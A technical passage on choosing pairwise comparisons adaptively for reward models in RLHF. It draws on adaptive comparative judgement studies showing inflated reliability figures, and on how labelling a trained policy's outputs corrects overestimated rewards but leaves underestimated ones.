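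Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose both the pair and the annotator. Each annotator has a reliability β for each subject, and picks the better of two responses with probability p = σ(β × reward gap). A vote's Fisher information about the reward gap is β²p(1 − p). At each step, the algorithm selects the pair and annotator that together most increase the determinant of the Fisher information matrix.

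A less reliable annotator can provide more information about the size of a reward gap when the gap is large. For a gap of 0.5, a vote from an annotator with β = 2 contains 3.3 times as much information as one from a less reliable annotator with β = 1. For a gap of 3, it contains only about a fifth as much, because the more reliable annotator almost always chooses the better response, so the vote hardly shows how much better it is.

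This advantage depends on knowing how often each annotator errs. The theory assumes these error rates are known, but in practice the developer estimates them from earlier votes. Liu and colleagues take the result as a reason to include annotators from several disciplines, such as non-lawyers for legal questions. But their model assumes that all annotators share the same underlying rewards. The result therefore supports using people with different error rates, but it doesn't show whether people from other fields would notice different things.

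They prove that, as votes accumulate, the estimated weights become normally distributed with the covariance of the best possible design. Ordinary error bars are therefore valid in the limit, even though the comparisons are chosen adaptively. In a simulation, more votes reduced the error in the weights but did not improve a policy that picked the highest estimated reward. The policy must eventually improve, since accurate enough weights give accurate rewards, but the result shows that better estimates may not help it at practical sample sizes. To address this, they train the policy on pessimistic rewards after collecting the data. On three preference datasets, including one with annotator identities, the combined selection also improved reward estimates and the choice of responses.

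### High reliability from coin tosses

School assessment shows what can go wrong when each item gets few votes. In adaptive comparative judgement, examiners compare pieces of schoolwork in pairs, and software chooses the pairs from earlier results. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes an early trial in which 28 judges assessed 357 design portfolios. The first four rounds used Swiss pairing. After that, the software looked for pairs in which one portfolio had estimated odds of 2 to 1 of winning, because a comparison at those odds still gives about 90% of the maximum information.

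The usual measure of success is scale separation reliability,

(variance of the fitted scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the fitted scores.

Reliability estimates how much of the spread in the scores is real. After 17 rounds, the standard deviation of the portfolios' scores was 4.45 times the typical standard error, so the reported reliability was 0.95. The judges had made only 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of the possible pairs.

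In 2015, Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment argued that adaptive pairing inflates this figure. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports simulations in which random data gave reliabilities above 0.8. The correct value was zero, because random data contain no real differences.

A calculation with Swiss pairing shows how this happens. Suppose that all responses are equally good and that each takes part in k comparisons. To a linear approximation,

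fitted reward = average fitted reward of its opponents + (4/k) × surplus wins.

With random pairing, the average fitted reward of a response's opponents is close to zero. Swiss pairing matches a response that wins its first few comparisons by chance with other early winners. Their high fitted rewards raise its own, and the same process lowers the fitted rewards of early losers.

In a large pool, the variance of the fitted rewards after 20 rounds is about 1.0, while the usual squared standard error is 4/20, or 0.2, so the reported reliability is about 0.8. With random pairing, the variance would also be about 0.2 and the reliability near zero. More rounds shrink the fitted rewards, but the ratio of their variance to the squared standard error rises to about 7.6 in the limit, which raises the reported reliability to 0.87.

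Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, explain why the fitting software can't detect this. The choice of pairs depends only on earlier results, so it adds only a constant to the log-likelihood. The same votes therefore give the same estimates whether the pairing was random or adaptive. However, adaptive pairing makes sets of votes that produce extreme estimates more likely. Ordinary standard errors are calculated as if the pairs had been fixed in advance.

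Liu and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the number of weights stays fixed while the number of votes keeps growing, whereas in a school assessment every essay adds another unknown score.

### Replies and repairs

Alastair Pollitt, who developed the method, replied that Bramley's simulations did not represent real data. Bramley and Vitello then tested adaptive and random pairing on the same 150 English essays, with about 14 comparisons per essay in the adaptive study and about 13 in the random one. The adaptive study's reported reliability was 0.97, but it fell to 0.84 after they corrected the spread of scores using 20 essays that judges had compared with each other. The random study's reliability was 0.72, but its scores agreed slightly better with outside measures of the students' work. Adaptive pairing may still have made the scores more precise, but it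 gave no clear gain in validity over random pairing.

Hamilton and Tawn reanalysed these data with several methods for shrinking extreme scores. The table shows the standard deviation of the fitted scores.

| Method | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All votes combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 4.60 | no finite estimate | 1.52 |
| Move each win total up to 0.3 towards half | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
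| Add a quarter of a win and a loss against an average essay | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| Add 0.3 wins and 0.3 losses, spread over all other essays | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |

The combined data contain about 31 comparisons per essay, so the spread of their scores is the best guide to the true spread. Shrinkage that works well for random pairs can leave adaptive scores more than twice as spread out as they should be. Hamilton and Tawn's simulations, with 100 items and 20 rounds, gave the same result for Swiss pairing, and the last method in the table again did best. In a reward model, inflated gaps between scores would in effect weaken the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point.

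The company that makes the assessment software also found this problem in its own tests. When two panels of judges assessed the same International Baccalaureate essays, the reported reliability was 0.95, but the correlation between the panels' rankings was only 0.64. The company's researchers, Rangel-Smith and Lynch, simulated 100 items over 40 rounds, repeating each setting 40 times, and recommended keeping paired items at least 1.5 to 2.5 units apart. At a gap of 1.5, the better item wins 82% of the time and a vote provides 60% of the maximum information, so following the recommendation gives up much of the advantage of comparing close pairs. The researchers also advised against trusting the reliability figure before 12 to 15 rounds.

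Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 was sensible, but asked whether adaptivity was worth having, since random selection gives a secure result with somewhat more judging. Kimbell prefers to adjust the degree of adaptivity to the task. Rangel-Smith and Lynch's simulations support both positions. Adaptive pairing reached a given true reliability ten rounds earlier than random pairing when judges could distinguish the items easily, but the inflation was worse with inexperienced judges.

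*The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm* (Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer) removes the feedback between uncertain scores. It first calibrates a reference set of 140 or 200 pieces of work with nearly random pairing and fixes their scores. Each new piece is then compared only with reference pieces close to its current estimated score. A lucky early win leads to comparisons with stronger pieces, but it doesn't change those pieces' scores. In a real assessment and in simulations, this method needed fewer comparisons than nearly random pairing without losing accuracy or increasing the spread of scores.

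A developer could do the same with a calibrated set of responses. The scores of these reference responses would need to be accurate, because an error in one would affect the score of every new response compared with it. Another option is Hamilton and Tawn's bootstrap correction, which estimates the bias by simulation and removes most of it. The correction requires a record of the selection algorithm, so Hamilton and Tawn couldn't apply it to Bramley and Vitello's essays, which had no such record.

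### Searching for the best response

Some adaptive rules are designed to find the best response with as few votes as possible. They soon stop comparing responses that look poor, so a response that loses its first few comparisons by chance can be left with a low estimate.

Suppose a large set of responses are all as good as a reference. Judges compare each with the reference four times, drop those with fewer than two wins, and compare the rest 16 more times. About 31% of the responses are dropped by chance, with an average win rate of 20%, far below the correct 50%. The rest end with an average win rate of 53%, which is still close to correct because the later votes dilute their early luck.

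This may be acceptable when someone needs only one good answer. It is less suitable for a reward model, which will later score responses that resemble the dropped ones. In a model with shared features, a few early losses can give a whole style of writing a low reward, and the rule then stops selecting the comparisons that would correct it. Selection by Fisher information avoids this particular problem because it favors pairs with little coverage, whatever their estimated reward.

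Reserving some labels for randomly chosen pairs also provides a fair test of the reward model, whereas accuracy on the adaptively chosen pairs mostly reflects how difficult the pairs selected by the rule are.

### Labelling the current policy's responses

Many developers choose comparisons adaptively without calculating how much information each one would provide. They train a policy, ask judges to compare its latest responses, refit the reward model and train the policy again. Because the policy is trained to increase estimated reward, judges most often see responses whose estimated rewards are currently high.

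Comparing pairs of the trained policy's own responses is an efficient way to find overestimates. In the earlier example, training at τ = 0.1 raised an overestimated response from 0.01% of the policy's responses to 69%. If judges now compare pairs from this policy, 43% of the pairs will contain that response and an alternative. A hundred pairs are enough to estimate its reward relative to equally good alternatives with a standard error of about 0.3, which would expose the overestimate. Only one in 5,000 random pairs from the starting policy would include the response.

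Underestimates are much harder to find this way. Suppose that the starting policy produces another response 10% of the time and that the response's estimated reward is too low by 1. After training, the policy produces it about once in 200,000 attempts, so judges would have to compare roughly 100,000 pairs to see it once. The estimate stays too low unless votes on similar responses happen to correct it. Repeated labelling therefore corrects overestimates but can leave good responses underrated indefinitely.

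Pairing each of the policy's responses with one from the starting policy would largely solve the problem in this example, because the underestimated response would appear in about 10% of pairs. The new policy's responses are still necessary because the starting policy almost never produces the overestimated one. Comparisons between the two policies also connect successive rounds of data. If judges compared only neighbouring versions of a policy, with 50 votes for each link, the standard error of the estimated difference between the first and tenth versions would be 0.85, three times that between neighbours. A neural reward model's shared features can reduce this error but don't guarantee a reliable link.

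Another remedy is to add a bonus for uncertainty when choosing responses to label. *RewardUQ* lists such exploration bonuses among the uses of reward uncertainty. An underestimated response with an estimated reward of −1 and a standard error of 0.63 would have an optimistic value of about 0.3, two standard errors higher, and might be chosen for another comparison. This optimism is compatible with pessimism during policy training, because a mistaken guess wastes only one label during data collection, while the final policy may repeat it for every user. The bonus can only help responses that some policy has generated.

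Experiments show that collecting new comparisons during training helps. Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies about once a week with new human votes. In a controlled test, they replaced some of the original comparisons with comparisons of newer models' responses, keeping the total at about 44,000. People preferred the policy trained on this mix to one trained only on the original data. Shen and colleagues also cite two studies in which labelling during training was more efficient than using a fixed dataset.

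These results don't show how much of the gain came from correcting overestimates and how much came from other benefits, such as giving judges better responses to compare. The gains can also be temporary, as in the earlier experiments with an expert model's feedback, where the policy overoptimised every updated reward. To test directly for remaining underestimates, researchers could save good responses that each new policy has stopped producing, keep them out of training, and ask judges to compare them with the responses it now produces most often.
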